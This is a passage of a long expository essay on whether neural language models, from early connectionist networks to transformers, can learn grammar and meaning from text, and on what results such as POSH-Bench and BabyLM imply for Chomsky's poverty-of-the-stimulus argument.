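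Firth, though, thought a word's neighbours gave only part of its meaning. He also wanted linguists to record who was speaking, what objects were around them and what effect the words had, so his work is poor support for the idea that text alone is enough. Brunila and LaViolette's *What company do words keep* (2022) found that Harris and Firth, whom textbooks usually cite together, held quite different theories of meaning. The strongest version of the hypothesis is in Sahlgren's *The distributional hypothesis* (2008), which argues that, given the assumptions of distributional research, a record of a word's contexts is a complete account of its linguistic meaning.

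### From counts to vectors

Suppose a program goes through some text and counts how often each of four words occurs near "eyes", "office", "court" and "milk". The counts here are invented.

| Word | eyes | office | court | milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oculist | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| eye-doctor | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| lawyer | 0 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| cow | 11 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in space, in this case a space with four dimensions. Two words with similar company point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which for counts runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same direction):

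cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄) / (length of a × length of b)

For "oculist" and "eye-doctor", the top of the fraction is 4 × 12 + 3 × 5 = 63. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so "oculist" has length √(16 + 9) = 5 and "eye-doctor" has length √(144 + 25) = 13. The cosine is 63/65, or about 0.97. The same calculation gives the cosines for the other pairs.

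| | eye-doctor | lawyer | cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| oculist | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| eye-doctor | | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| lawyer | | | 0 |

"Eye-doctor" has much larger counts than "oculist", but this doesn't affect the cosine, which depends only on direction. "Lawyer" comes out closer to "oculist" than "cow" does because lawyers and oculists both have offices, even though the program has no information about what an office is.

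An obvious weakness of the method is that "hot" and "cold" get similar vectors even though they are opposites, because people use both words to describe weather, drinks and baths. Counts are better at showing what kind of thing a word is about than exactly what it means. They also give "bank" a single vector, although the word can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money.

### What prediction rewards

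Language models also use vectors, but the numbers in them come from training the model to predict the next word, and nobody chooses what each number stands for. Defenders of neural learning think this task is much harder than it sounds.

A model can't predict text well by memorising it. Schüle (2024) calculates in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten words. Almost every long string is new, so to predict well a model must find regularities that carry over from old strings to new ones. Futrell and Mahowald illustrate this with the decimal expansion of 3227/555, which is 5.8144144144... Anyone who notices that "144" repeats can work out that the millionth decimal is 4 without doing the division that far.

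Text has many kinds of regularities. Grammar is one, since a model that has learned subject-verb agreement will better predict the word after "The keys to the cabinet". Topic is another, because "jury" is more likely in a report of a trial than in a recipe. Knowing facts also improves prediction. If a model has learned only that a city's name should follow "The capital of France is", and gives each of 1,000 cities the same probability, its error on "Paris" is about ten bits. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 1/2, the error is one bit. In one of Schüle's examples, a request to translate "sea otter" into French, the best prediction is the correct translation, "loutre de mer".

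This is a good argument that training pushes a model towards grammar and facts, but it doesn't show how far. Training rewards a shortcut as much as real grammar if both predict the next word equally well. It also rewards popular mistakes, because the target is what people write, whether or not it is true. Researchers have to test how much a particular model has learned.

### From the past tense to transformers

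In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland took up a case that many people regarded as proof that speakers follow rules. Young children often say "came" and "went" correctly at first, then start saying "comed" and "goed", and only later return to the right forms. If an experimenter convinces them that "rick" is an action, they say that somebody "ricked" yesterday. They have never heard "ricked", so they seem to have learned a rule about adding "-ed".

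Rumelhart and McClelland proposed that a rule could describe what speakers do without being stored in their heads. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape people can describe with a rule even though it comes from balls of wax pressing against each other.

Their network had 460 input units, which encoded the sounds of a verb such as "come", and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. An adjustable connection ran from every input to every output, 211,600 in all. After each attempt, the program compared the output with the correct form. If an output unit was off when it should have been on, the program strengthened its connections from the active inputs, and if it was on when it should have been off, the program weakened them.

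Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it learned them fairly well. They then added 410 more verbs, most of them regular. For about the next twenty rounds, the network favoured forms like "comed" over "came" for the common irregular verbs. After that the correct forms gradually recovered, and by round 200 it made almost no mistakes on the 420 verbs. It had gone through the same stages as children without being given a rule.

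Two years later Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, called the model a tour de force but argued that it was wrong. Among other things, they objected to its explanation of the children's errors. The model made these errors because the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20% to 80% between one round and the next. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that this change was more abrupt than anything a child experiences, but pointed out that children's vocabularies do go through a period of explosive growth.

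Pinker and Prince also objected that the network could not distinguish certain words. It encoded a word as a set of overlapping groups of three sounds, without recording how many times each group occurred. If every letter stood for one sound, "banana" and "bananana" would have the same encoding. Another difficulty is that people readily add "-ed" to an invented verb as odd as "ploamph", whereas the network's output depended heavily on how much a new verb resembled the ones it had learned. Pinker and Prince concluded that the facts about the past tense were good evidence for rules.

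Some of these objections apply only to this network, since another network could encode words differently. The point about odd-sounding verbs is more serious, because a network that learns by similarity should have trouble with unfamiliar-sounding words. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had won the argument. They were more confident that the model's main ideas had spread through the study of language and drawn attention to the statistical structure of language.

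The past-tense network took in one word at a time and could not process a sentence. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman, a linguist by training, published a network that could. After each word, the program copied the network's internal state and fed it back in with the next word, which gave the network some memory of what had come before. Elman trained it to predict the next word in thousands of two- and three-word sentences that he had generated from a vocabulary of 29 words. When he compared the internal states that different words produced, those for nouns grouped together, apart from those for verbs, and among the nouns, living things were separate from objects. Although Elman had not labelled any of the words, the network had sorted them much as Harris's linguists did by hand, because this helped it predict the next word.

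Elman's sentences were short and artificial, and for a long time few people expected the approach to work on real language. Futrell and Mahowald quote several researchers who were sympathetic to statistical learning but thought that such networks scaled badly. They also quote a sentence generated by a 2011 network, one of the best of its day, "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests".

Faster computers and much more text made a large difference, as did the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and that most language models now use. A transformer starts with a vector for each word. In an operation called attention, it compares that vector with the vectors of the earlier words, weights each earlier word by its estimated relevance, and mixes some of their content into the vector. It repeats this operation through many layers. This lets it use the earlier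 words directly, whereas Elman's network had to compress all the earlier text into one running state.

When the network has to choose a verb after "The keys to the cabinet", attention can bring in the plural from "keys" directly, however many words lie between. Attention also lets an ambiguous word such as "bank" have a different vector in each context. Schüle's example is "play", which gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". The drawback is the amount of computation, because doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Transformers are very different from Elman's network, but those that write text are trained on the same task, predicting the next word.

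### Memorising and generalising

The largest networks have more than enough weights to memorise their training text, so they could do that and learn nothing about other sentences. Statisticians call this overfitting, and they traditionally advised keeping models small to avoid it. Chomsky similarly argues that, since countless grammars fit what a child hears, something has to rule most of them out in advance.

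According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), people expected a model's error on new data to trace a U as the model grew, because a very small model can't capture the pattern and a very large one starts to fit chance features of its training data. Experiments in the late 2010s showed that the curve often continues beyond the U. If researchers keep adding weights after the model can fit its training data perfectly, the error on new data may start to fall again, an effect they call double descent.

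A simple case makes the second fall look less strange. Suppose a learner has to draw a curve through three points, where y is 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The flat line y = 1 fits all of them, and so does y = 1 + 2x − 3x² + x³. At x = 3 the flat line predicts 1 and the other curve predicts 7, and the three points alone give no reason to prefer either curve.

The old remedy was to forbid curves like the second. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends allowing every curve but adding a penalty that grows with the power of x:

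penalty = Σ γʲ wⱼ²

Here wⱼ is the number in front of xʲ, and γ is a number greater than 1. With γ = 2, the flat line has a penalty of 1 and the other curve has a penalty of 1 + 2 × 2² + 4 × 3² + 8 × 1² = 53, so the learner chooses the flat line. If a fourth measurement then shows that y is 7 at x = 3, the learner can switch to the other curve, because the penalty did not rule it out. A learner that could draw only straight lines could not fit all four measurements.

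An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to others that fit its data equally well. Wilson calls a preference like this penalty a soft bias, in contrast to a hard restriction, which excludes some answers altogether. Large networks seem to have a soft bias towards simple solutions even without a penalty, because of their design and the way training adjusts their weights. A network just big enough to fit its data can do so in very few ways, perhaps only one, and the result may be erratic. A bigger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find one of the simpler ones.

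Soft biases can also produce behavior that people thought had to be built in. Engineers designed convolutional networks for images so that when an object moves across the picture, the network's response moves with it. Transformers have no such restriction. Yet Wilson reports that after training, image transformers can follow this pattern even more closely than convolutional networks do, because small errors in practice keep convolutional networks from following it exactly.

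The theory is incomplete. According to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), researchers understand about 95% of double descent but can't yet say in general when fitting noise in the data does harm. Wilson is more confident and thinks decades-old mathematical tools already explain most of what surprised people.

Even so, this is a serious reply to Chomsky. The preference that every learner needs does not have to be a list of possible grammars, or even be about language. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that hard innate limits on grammar are still possible, but that the need to generalise no longer makes them look inevitable.

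The reply has a gap, because a general preference for simple solutions helps a child only if the right rule is the simple one. In Chomsky's favourite example, forming a question by moving the first "is" to the front looks simpler than moving the "is" of the main clause, but it is the wrong rule. What counts as simple for a network depends on its design, so nobody can tell from the theory alone which rule it will learn.

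### Meaning as a role

The case covers meaning as well as grammar. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that models trained on text probably capture much of what words mean. The paper starts from the theory that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its role, that is, its relations to other concepts.

Their best example is "postage stamp". Most people picture a small piece of gummed paper, but a country could make its stamps out of glass, track them entirely online, or issue stamps larger than a house for very large parcels. People who had never seen such stamps would still recognise them, because a stamp is roughly something one pays for and attaches to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. The meaning depends on "pay", "letter" and "deliver", so when people began to pay by credit card, they knew at once that they could buy stamps that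 way.

Similarly, most people who learn that force equals mass times acceleration can't say what forces or masses ultimately are, but they understand something by the equation, mostly how the three quantities are related.

Text can carry information about these relations because people with concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them. They also mention AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training included no zinc ions, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

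Piantadosi and Hill accept that seeing and handling things would enrich a model's concepts. They treat reference, the link between a word and the things it picks out, as one part of a concept's role that some concepts lack. They compare a model to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew that water is H₂O. Those people lacked part of the modern concept, but the word still had meaning for them. Critics answer that a concept like "coconut" without any link to coconuts lacks its most important part.

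The theory also has a problem unrelated to machines. No two people connect "stamp" with exactly the same ideas, so its supporters must explain which connections fix the meaning and which are just beliefs about stamps. But the theory does answer Searle. If a meaning is a pattern of relations, the right kind of formal symbol manipulation might produce meaning, and his premise that it never could would be false. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the researchers in a 2022 survey of the field agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

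Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, says that today's language models understand what they write, and in much the same way as people do.

Hinton's argument begins with a small network that he described in 1986. He trained it on 100 of 104 facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian. Each fact linked two people by a relationship, such as "Colin has-mother Victoria". The network could then complete most or all of the remaining four. It had learned to represent each person as a set of features, such as their generation and branch of the family, and it used these features to work out the answers. Hinton regards today's models as much larger versions of this one.

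Hinton therefore rejects the description of language models as autocomplete. Old autocomplete programs stored common phrases and looked up what usually came next. A language model turns words into features and uses the interactions between those features to predict the next word. Hinton compares words to building blocks that can change shape to fit their neighbours, and he thinks that understanding a sentence means finding shapes that fit together. He adds that predicting the next word of a good answer really well requires understanding the question.

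In a 2023 television interview, Geoffrey Hinton described a puzzle he had given GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The rooms in a house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants all the rooms to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that the blue rooms needed repainting and the yellow ones did not.

The puzzle is good evidence against crude lookup, though a single puzzle can't rule out that the model had seen similar ones. The claim that good prediction requires understanding is weaker, because Searle denied it when he imagined a man giving perfect answers in a language he doesn't understand. Hinton's account of what understanding is makes a stronger argument. If people understand sentences by fitting features together, and models do the same, then a critic has to say what else people do when they understand. Searle would say that people are conscious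 of what the words mean, and Hinton's account of features does not explain consciousness.

### Two versions of the case

People who defend learning from statistics don't all draw the same conclusion about Chomsky. In the strong version, children and networks alike need no innate knowledge of language, only a general bias towards simple solutions and enough examples. Some who hold this view, like Piantadosi in 2023, also think language models refute Chomsky's approach to linguistics. In the 1980s, Pinker and Prince called the corresponding view eliminative connectionism, the idea that networks would replace rules in explanations of the mind and that rules would be rough summaries at best.

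Futrell and Mahowald take a moderate position. They think the structures linguists describe are real, but that a learner can acquire them without having them built in. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined aliens able to predict everything people do from the physics of their atoms. The aliens could predict that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but without the ideas of belief and desire they would miss the simple explanation that somebody wants coffee. Similarly, a researcher could trace every weight that makes a model produce "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and still miss the fact that English verbs agree with their subjects.

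The moderate version also allows innate biases, even ones specific to language. Futrell and Mahowald suggest only that these biases might be preferences rather than absolute limits, and that linguists should look for them with an open mind.

The success of language models supports the moderate version more than the strong one. The models have learned a great deal of grammar that nobody built in, but they were trained on far more words than any child hears. A preference that is enough for a learner with trillions of words might not be enough for a three-year-old.

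## Whether neural networks can learn grammar from a child's share of language

Large neural networks learn English grammar. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the grammatical sentence in more than 90% of pairs in every category of POSH-Bench, a 2026 test built from constructions that linguists often cite when they argue that grammar is innate. But such models learn from far more words than anyone could hear in a lifetime, and Chomsky's claim is about children, who learn grammar from tens of millions of words by the age of five. His defenders and critics disagree about whether a learner with no built-in grammar could do the same.

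### How much a child hears

Many estimates of how many words a child hears start from Betty Hart and Todd Risley's studies of American families, which give a figure of about 30,000 words a day, or 11 million a year. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, use a range of 10 to 33 million words by the age of three. For the age of five, Yang and colleagues cite one estimate of 10 to 35 million and another of 6 to 60 million, a tenfold range.

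In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024), Lan, Chemla and Katzir calculated how many years a child, hearing words at Hart and Risley's rate, would take to hear as much language as several networks were trained on.

| Training text | Approximate words | Years of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children, from the CHILDES archive | 8.6 million | 10 months |
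| Part of English Wikipedia | 90 million | 8 years |
| GPT-2's text | 8 billion | 730 years |
| GPT-3's text | 114 billion | 10,300 years |

The kind of language differs too. Sentences in Wikipedia average 25 words, against five in American adults' speech to children.

If a network learns a grammatical rule from more text than a child hears, the result is less relevant to children, since the network may have needed the extra text. A failure is more telling, because the network did not learn the rule even with that extra text.

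### Artificial languages with the evidence removed

The simplest way to test the argument is to remove the evidence completely. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, generated 120,000 sentences from a miniature English with 66 words and trained networks either to repeat a statement or to turn it into a yes/no question. The networks practised repeating statements like "My walrus that will eat can giggle", but they never saw one turned into a question, which would have shown whether English speakers move the first auxiliary or the main clause's.

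The researchers trained 1,200 recurrent networks, which, like Elman's, carry a running state from word to word. The networks covered six designs and two versions of the language, with 100 random sets of starting weights for each combination. Five of the six designs got more than 94% of familiar kinds of sentence exactly right. On the withheld questions even the best design got only about 13% exactly right, so the researchers looked at the first word alone. In the walrus question, starting with "can" fits the correct rule, and starting with "will" fits the rule of moving the first auxiliary.

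Only one design strongly favoured the correct word. Chance also played a large part, since one network scored almost perfectly while most others of the same design failed. But all six designs did better when the language included agreement, as in "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks". In this sentence "do" has to match "walruses" rather than the closer noun "newt", which is a clue that phrases matter.

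The successful design might have had a general preference for rules about phrases, or it might just have suited this task. To find out, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, added a second task, putting past-tense sentences into the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will write "swim". Again the training sentences fitted both this rule and the correct one, which makes the verb agree with its subject.

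The table shows how often typical networks followed the rule based on phrases. A GRU is a kind of recurrent network, and a tree network combines words in an order the researchers supply.

| Network | Questions | Present tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU with one form of attention | 78% | 0% |
| GRU with brackets around the phrases in its text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree network with the correct phrases | 99% | 94% |
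| Tree network with the same wrong grouping for every sentence | 5% | 7% |

None of the ordinary networks passed both tests, and marking the phrases with brackets did not help enough. The tree network with the correct phrases passed both. It also learned the linear rules when the researchers gave it training sentences that clearly followed them, so it favored rules based on phrase structure but was not limited to them.

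McCoy and colleagues concluded that children need a bias towards phrase structure, at least if they learn from strings of words alone. The tree network had an unfair advantage, however, because it received the correct analysis of every sentence, while a child would have to work out the phrases. McCoy and colleagues allow that children might do this from intonation or meaning, and need not be born expecting particular trees.

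Later researchers turned to transformers. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on text that fitted both rules and compared five training tasks, including next-word prediction and, as in the earlier experiments, turning one sentence into another. Yang and colleagues list next-word prediction among the changes that have improved results, along with much longer training, more varied sentences and information about what the sentences mean. Next-word prediction may help because a network that has to predict the statements as well as the questions has more to gain from learning how statements are built.

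So a network can come to favour the right rule without being given syntax trees or seeing a sentence that rules out the alternatives. But most of these successes come from small artificial languages, which are far tidier than the language children hear.

### Real speech to children

Yedetore and colleagues used real speech from CHILDES, 9.6 million words of North American English with the children's own words left out. They trained transformers and LSTMs, another kind of recurrent network, to predict the next word. Both kinds predicted new speech better than a good model based on counts of five-word sequences. On many other points of grammar, most of the trained networks scored above 90%.

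The researchers then tested the networks on questions. From a statement such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", they made six candidate questions and checked which one each network gave the highest probability. The correct type, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was the second least common choice. The most common was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which has the first auxiliary at the front and no auxiliary in the main clause.

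The researchers also counted "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?", since it at least puts the right auxiliary at the front. The children in Crain and Nakayama's study often made mistakes that look like this. Even so, the two types together made up 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers', less than the 33% that random picking would have given.

A second experiment trained networks on 10,870 pairs of a statement and its question. They almost always got the first word of ordinary questions right. On questions where the first-auxiliary rule and the correct rule give different answers, they followed the first-auxiliary rule more often. Some of their choices followed neither rule and depended on the particular words. For certain pairs of auxiliaries, the networks usually put the same one first, wherever it stood in the statement.

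When the researchers trained the networks on all the speech before training them on questions, the LSTMs improved modestly and the transformers got worse. This counts somewhat against the idea that children learn about phrases from the rest of the language.

Yedetore and colleagues lean towards the nativist side. They argue that LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners of text available, so if speech to children clearly showed that questions depend on phrases, these networks would probably have learned it. But the networks had only about ten months' worth of language, while the children in Crain and Nakayama's study were between three and five years old. The order in which networks see text may also matter. According to *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024), Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen found in 2023 that networks learn rules about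 phrases more readily if they start with simple language such as speech to children.

### Islands and their exceptions

Questions beginning with "who" and "what" provide a second test. In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", "what" stands for the thing devoured, and there is a gap after "devoured" where its name would normally go. Linguists call "what" the filler. The filler can be far from the gap, but some phrases, called islands, can't contain a gap, so "I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured last night" is ungrammatical.

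Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, measured whether networks know this. They compared four versions of each sentence:

| | Gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| "what" | I know what the lion devoured yesterday. | *I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. |
| "that" | *I know that the lion devoured yesterday. | I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. |

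A network that connects fillers with gaps should assign "yesterday" a lower surprisal after "what the lion devoured" than after "that the lion devoured", and "the gazelle" a higher one. Surprisal is the same prediction error, measured in bits, that training uses. Inside an island these differences should shrink, because "what" gives no reason to expect a gap there.

All four neural networks connected fillers with gaps and learned most of the islands. The one trained on the least text, 90 million words of Wikipedia, did about as well as GPT-3. The 2024 version of the article concluded, as Futrell (2026) quotes it, that the networks learned from "even a childhood's quantity of linguistic input", with some failures. An earlier study, *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018), found that two recurrent networks both missed the ban on gaps inside subjects and that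 each missed one other island.

Ninety million words is a generous childhood. Children respond to some islands at about three, when they have heard perhaps a third as much.

Lan and colleagues went after the exceptions. A second gap can make a forbidden gap acceptable:

- *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon.
- I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon.

In the good sentence, John is talking to somebody, and this will annoy that same person. Linguists call the gap after "talking to" parasitic because it depends on the gap after "annoy". Something similar happens with "and". "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but adding "you" after "annoy" makes it ungrammatical.

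The researchers generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for the pattern with "and". A network passed a set if it gave the grammatical continuation ("soon") even a slightly higher probability than the ungrammatical one ("you"). GPT-3 did best of the seven networks, but after training on the equivalent of ten thousand years of listening, it passed only 40.9% of the parasitic gap sets and 71.6% of the others.

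To test whether the networks had failed because they were bad learners, Lan and colleagues retrained one of them on text with many extra examples of both patterns, and it improved considerably. They took this as tentative evidence that the network could learn the patterns but that ordinary text contains too few examples of them, as Chomsky argues about the speech children hear.

This test is stricter than it looks. People almost always name someone after "annoy", so a network might have learned about the gap and still give "you" a higher probability than "soon". Lan and colleagues therefore used a second measure, which tests whether "who" makes the gap more likely than "that" does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "who" the error is 9 bits for "soon" and 5 for "you", and that after "that" it is 14 for "soon" and 5 for "you". The network fails the first measure because "you" has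 the smaller error after "who". It passes the second because the disadvantage of "soon" is only 4 bits after "who", compared with 9 after "that".

GPT-2's score on parasitic gaps depends heavily on the measure, at about 6% by the first and 69% by the second. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, also blamed the test sentences. For instance, "John's talking to" can mean "John is talking to", which makes the sentence hard to follow even for a person. Removing sentences like that raised GPT-2's scores only to 7% and 73%. On cleaner sentences, which a Google model wrote to a strict template, it scored 60% and 80%. But there were only ten of these, so 60% means six right answers, and GPT-2 was trained on 730 years' worth of text. The reply weakens Lan and colleagues' evidence of failure but does not show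 that a child's share of language would be enough.

Lan and Katzir are cautious about the method too. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) treat networks as stand-ins for a learner with no special preparation for language, but consider them of only limited help so far.

### The BabyLM challenges

In the BabyLM Challenge, held yearly since 2023, researchers compete to build the best language model they can from a small amount of text. One track allows up to 10 million words, about what a child hears in a year, and another allows up to 100 million. The organisers want both cheaper training methods and a better understanding of how children learn.

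The winners show how far these two aims can diverge. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) examined the winners' training data in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, took only a third of its training text from the official collection. About 19% of its text was transcribed speech, and about 10% was speech to children. The 2025 winner at 10 million words used no speech to children. Most winning models also learn partly by guessing hidden words from the words on both sides, whereas a child hears a sentence from beginning to end.

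A further problem is that networks usually go through their text several times. The rules set no limit on this until 2025, when the organisers capped it at ten passes. Ten passes over 100 million words is a billion words, or about 90 years of listening. The organisers reply that people remember what they have heard and can go on learning from it. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified this, and it seems unlikely that a toddler can replay every sentence ten times.

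Bazin and colleagues found that networks trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally fall short of people on tests of grammar, and that making the text more childlike has mixed effects. Arranging the text by hand from easy to hard has not reliably helped either. Methods that use the network's own predictions to order the text do better, though they may have little to do with how children learn. The 2026 challenge added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, which is overdue, since nearly all the evidence so far is about English.

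### POSH-Bench

BabyLM entries compete on broad tests of grammar, in which easy points can hide failures on the constructions that Chomsky's argument is about. Yang and colleagues built POSH-Bench for those constructions. It has four groups of minimal pairs, with 500 pairs in each of nine categories:

- Questions: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against "Did the man who read the book will leave?"
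- Islands: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- Reflexives, words like "herself": "The boy said the girl likes herself" against "The boy said the girl likes himself".
- "Wanna": "When do you wanna laugh?" against "Who do you wanna laugh?"

In the last pair, "Who do you want to kiss?" can become "Who do you wanna kiss?", but "Who do you want to laugh?" can't become "Who do you wanna laugh?", because the person being asked about is the one who would laugh. Children get this right by about age four.

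The researchers built training texts of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The three smaller texts are about three quarters transcribed speech, including film subtitles, and the rest is simple writing such as children's stories. In these three, the researchers deleted the sentences that could directly teach the rules for questions and reflexives. For questions, that meant every question with a relative clause in its subject, and they preferred to delete too much rather than too little. A check of 1,000 remaining sentences for each rule found none that could directly teach the question rule and six that could directly teach the reflexive rule. The 100-million-word text still contains such sentences, and most of it is writing.

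The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the network gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million | Counts of five-word runs, 100 million | GPT-2, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68 | 72 | 82 | 64 | 95 |
| Questions | 56 | 54 | 52 | 58 | 79 |
| Reflexives | 53 | 65 | 73 | 43 | 78 |
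| "Wanna" | 78 | 85 | 92 | 74 | 44 |

Islands are the best result for the critics of innate grammar, since the transformers averaged well above chance after 10 million words and improved steadily with more. However, at 10 million words they scored 94% on islands beginning with words like "whether" but only 37% on gaps inside complex noun phrases such as "Ruth who helped the girl". Their score on the complex noun phrases rose to 65% at 100 million words.

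The models did poorly on questions, the standard example. The transformers started just above chance and fell to chance as the amount of training text increased. With every amount of text, they scored lower than a program that only counts five-word sequences and cannot represent a relative clause. The LSTMs ended below chance, at 45%.

The high scores on "wanna" are weak evidence that the models learned grammar. "Who do you wanna laugh" is exactly five words long, so the counting program processes the whole sentence at once, and it did as well as the transformer when both were trained on 10 million words. GPT-2 probably did badly because people rarely write "wanna" in the sort of text it was trained on. For reflexives, the improvement came mostly from sentences like the one about the boy and the girl, where matching "herself" to the nearest noun gives the right answer. On sentences like "The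 boy said the girl's dad likes himself", the transformers reached only 55%.

Putting the deciding sentences back made little difference. Transformers trained on 10 million words scored 56% on questions when those sentences were left out and 55% when they were included, so anything the networks learned about questions came from other sentences.

GPT-5.4 got at least 96% on each kind of question, but the researchers tested it slightly differently, asking it directly which of the two sentences was grammatical. Its training data probably also included many discussions of these constructions by linguists. Still, GPT-2, which has the same design as the network trained on 100 million words, reached 79%, so more text does eventually help a network of this kind.

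### Adding trees or a memory limit

If ordinary networks lack the right preference, researchers can try giving them one. Yang and colleagues tried three kinds on the 10-million-word text.

In one experiment, the network was trained on strings of brackets before it saw any English. The strings contained several kinds of bracket, and every opening bracket needed a closing one later. This could give the network a mild bias toward nested structure without teaching it any grammar.

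Another used syntax trees, which a parsing program produced for every training sentence. Training pushed the network to attend more to words that are close together in the tree, even if they are far apart in the sentence. This is much stronger help, and a child has no parsing program to provide it.

The third was a memory limit. The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children learn languages well partly because they can't hold much in mind, which makes them concentrate on small pieces. The researchers imitated this by reducing the network's attention to each earlier word. They subtracted the word's distance multiplied by 0.6ᵗ, where t grows with each pass through the text. A word ten places back loses 10 points when t is 0, 3.6 when t is 2, and 0.06 when t is 10. By the end of training, the network can attend freely to the whole passage.

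Trees helped most on broad tests of grammar, followed by the memory limit. On POSH-Bench the gains were small and scattered. Trees helped somewhat with questions and reflexives, while brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands. No single addition improved everything, which is discouraging for the idea that a simple preference for phrases would close the gap with children. The researchers note that they tried only one version of each idea.

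### What each side may infer

Nativists can say that no network trained on only as much language as a child hears has yet learned the rule for questions. The older half of Crain and Nakayama's children got most of their questions right. On reflexives, children score 57.5% at about age four and 89% at about six, while the transformers still scored 73% after about nine years' worth of words. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the children had to speak or act something out, but children do end up with the adult rules and the small networks don't.

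The networks may lack something other than knowledge of grammar, such as a better memory, an interest in what people mean, or some general preference that nobody has thought of. The experiments with added biases make the nativists' case harder to argue in one respect, because giving a network roughly the kind of structure linguists propose helped only a little.

Their opponents can say that networks with no built-in grammar learned a good deal about islands from 10 million words, though linguists had long treated islands as prime candidates for innate knowledge. Futrell and Mahowald recall that as late as 2015 linguists were claiming that statistics alone could never separate "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" Results like these count against the view that such things can't be learned without innate grammar, but they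 don't show that the networks know what a six-year-old knows. A score of 68% is better than guessing, but a child who got a third of such sentences wrong would still be learning English.

The evidence therefore neither proves nor refutes the last step of Chomsky's argument, that children have innate knowledge of language in particular. Further failures by networks wouldn't prove it, because the next design might succeed. Refuting it would require a network that learns all four constructions from something like 30 million words of ordinary speech, without trees and without tricks like counting five-word sequences.

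### Speech, text and sight

Part of the gap may come from the networks' input. Children hear speech, in which pauses and changes of pitch often mark where a phrase ends. They also usually have some idea of what the speaker is talking about, and they can reply. Transcripts leave all this out, but they also remove some difficulties children face, because the words are already separated and clearly identified.

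Meaning may be the most important thing missing from the networks' training data. In 2024 Aditya Yedetore and Najoung Kim found that transformers were more likely to learn rules about phrases when their training included information about what the sentences meant. This fits the idea that understanding a sentence helps a child find its phrases. It doesn't fully explain how children learn grammar, because a child in a busy room often can't tell which thing somebody is talking about.

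Writing is not always worse training material than speech. Yang and colleagues conclude from a statistical analysis that their childlike text taught the networks more about questions, reflexives and "wanna" than Wikipedia did. But in their raw scores for questions, transformers trained on Wikipedia did better at every training set size, with 60% against 52% at 100 million words. Wikipedia's long sentences probably contain more relative clauses. If so, children learn the rule for forming questions from the less helpful kind of language, which makes their achievement more impressive.

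Wilcox and colleagues note that in some cultures adults seldom speak directly to children, and the children learn the language anyway, presumably in large part by overhearing it.

Children don't need sight to learn language either. Yang and colleagues cite Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's work on blind children, who learn to speak without seeing what people are talking about. This is a good reason to doubt that adding pictures would close the gap, but it doesn't show that text alone would be enough. A blind child still hears people's voices, handles the cup somebody is naming, and gets an answer when she asks for more milk.

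## Impossible languages and whether language models explain anything

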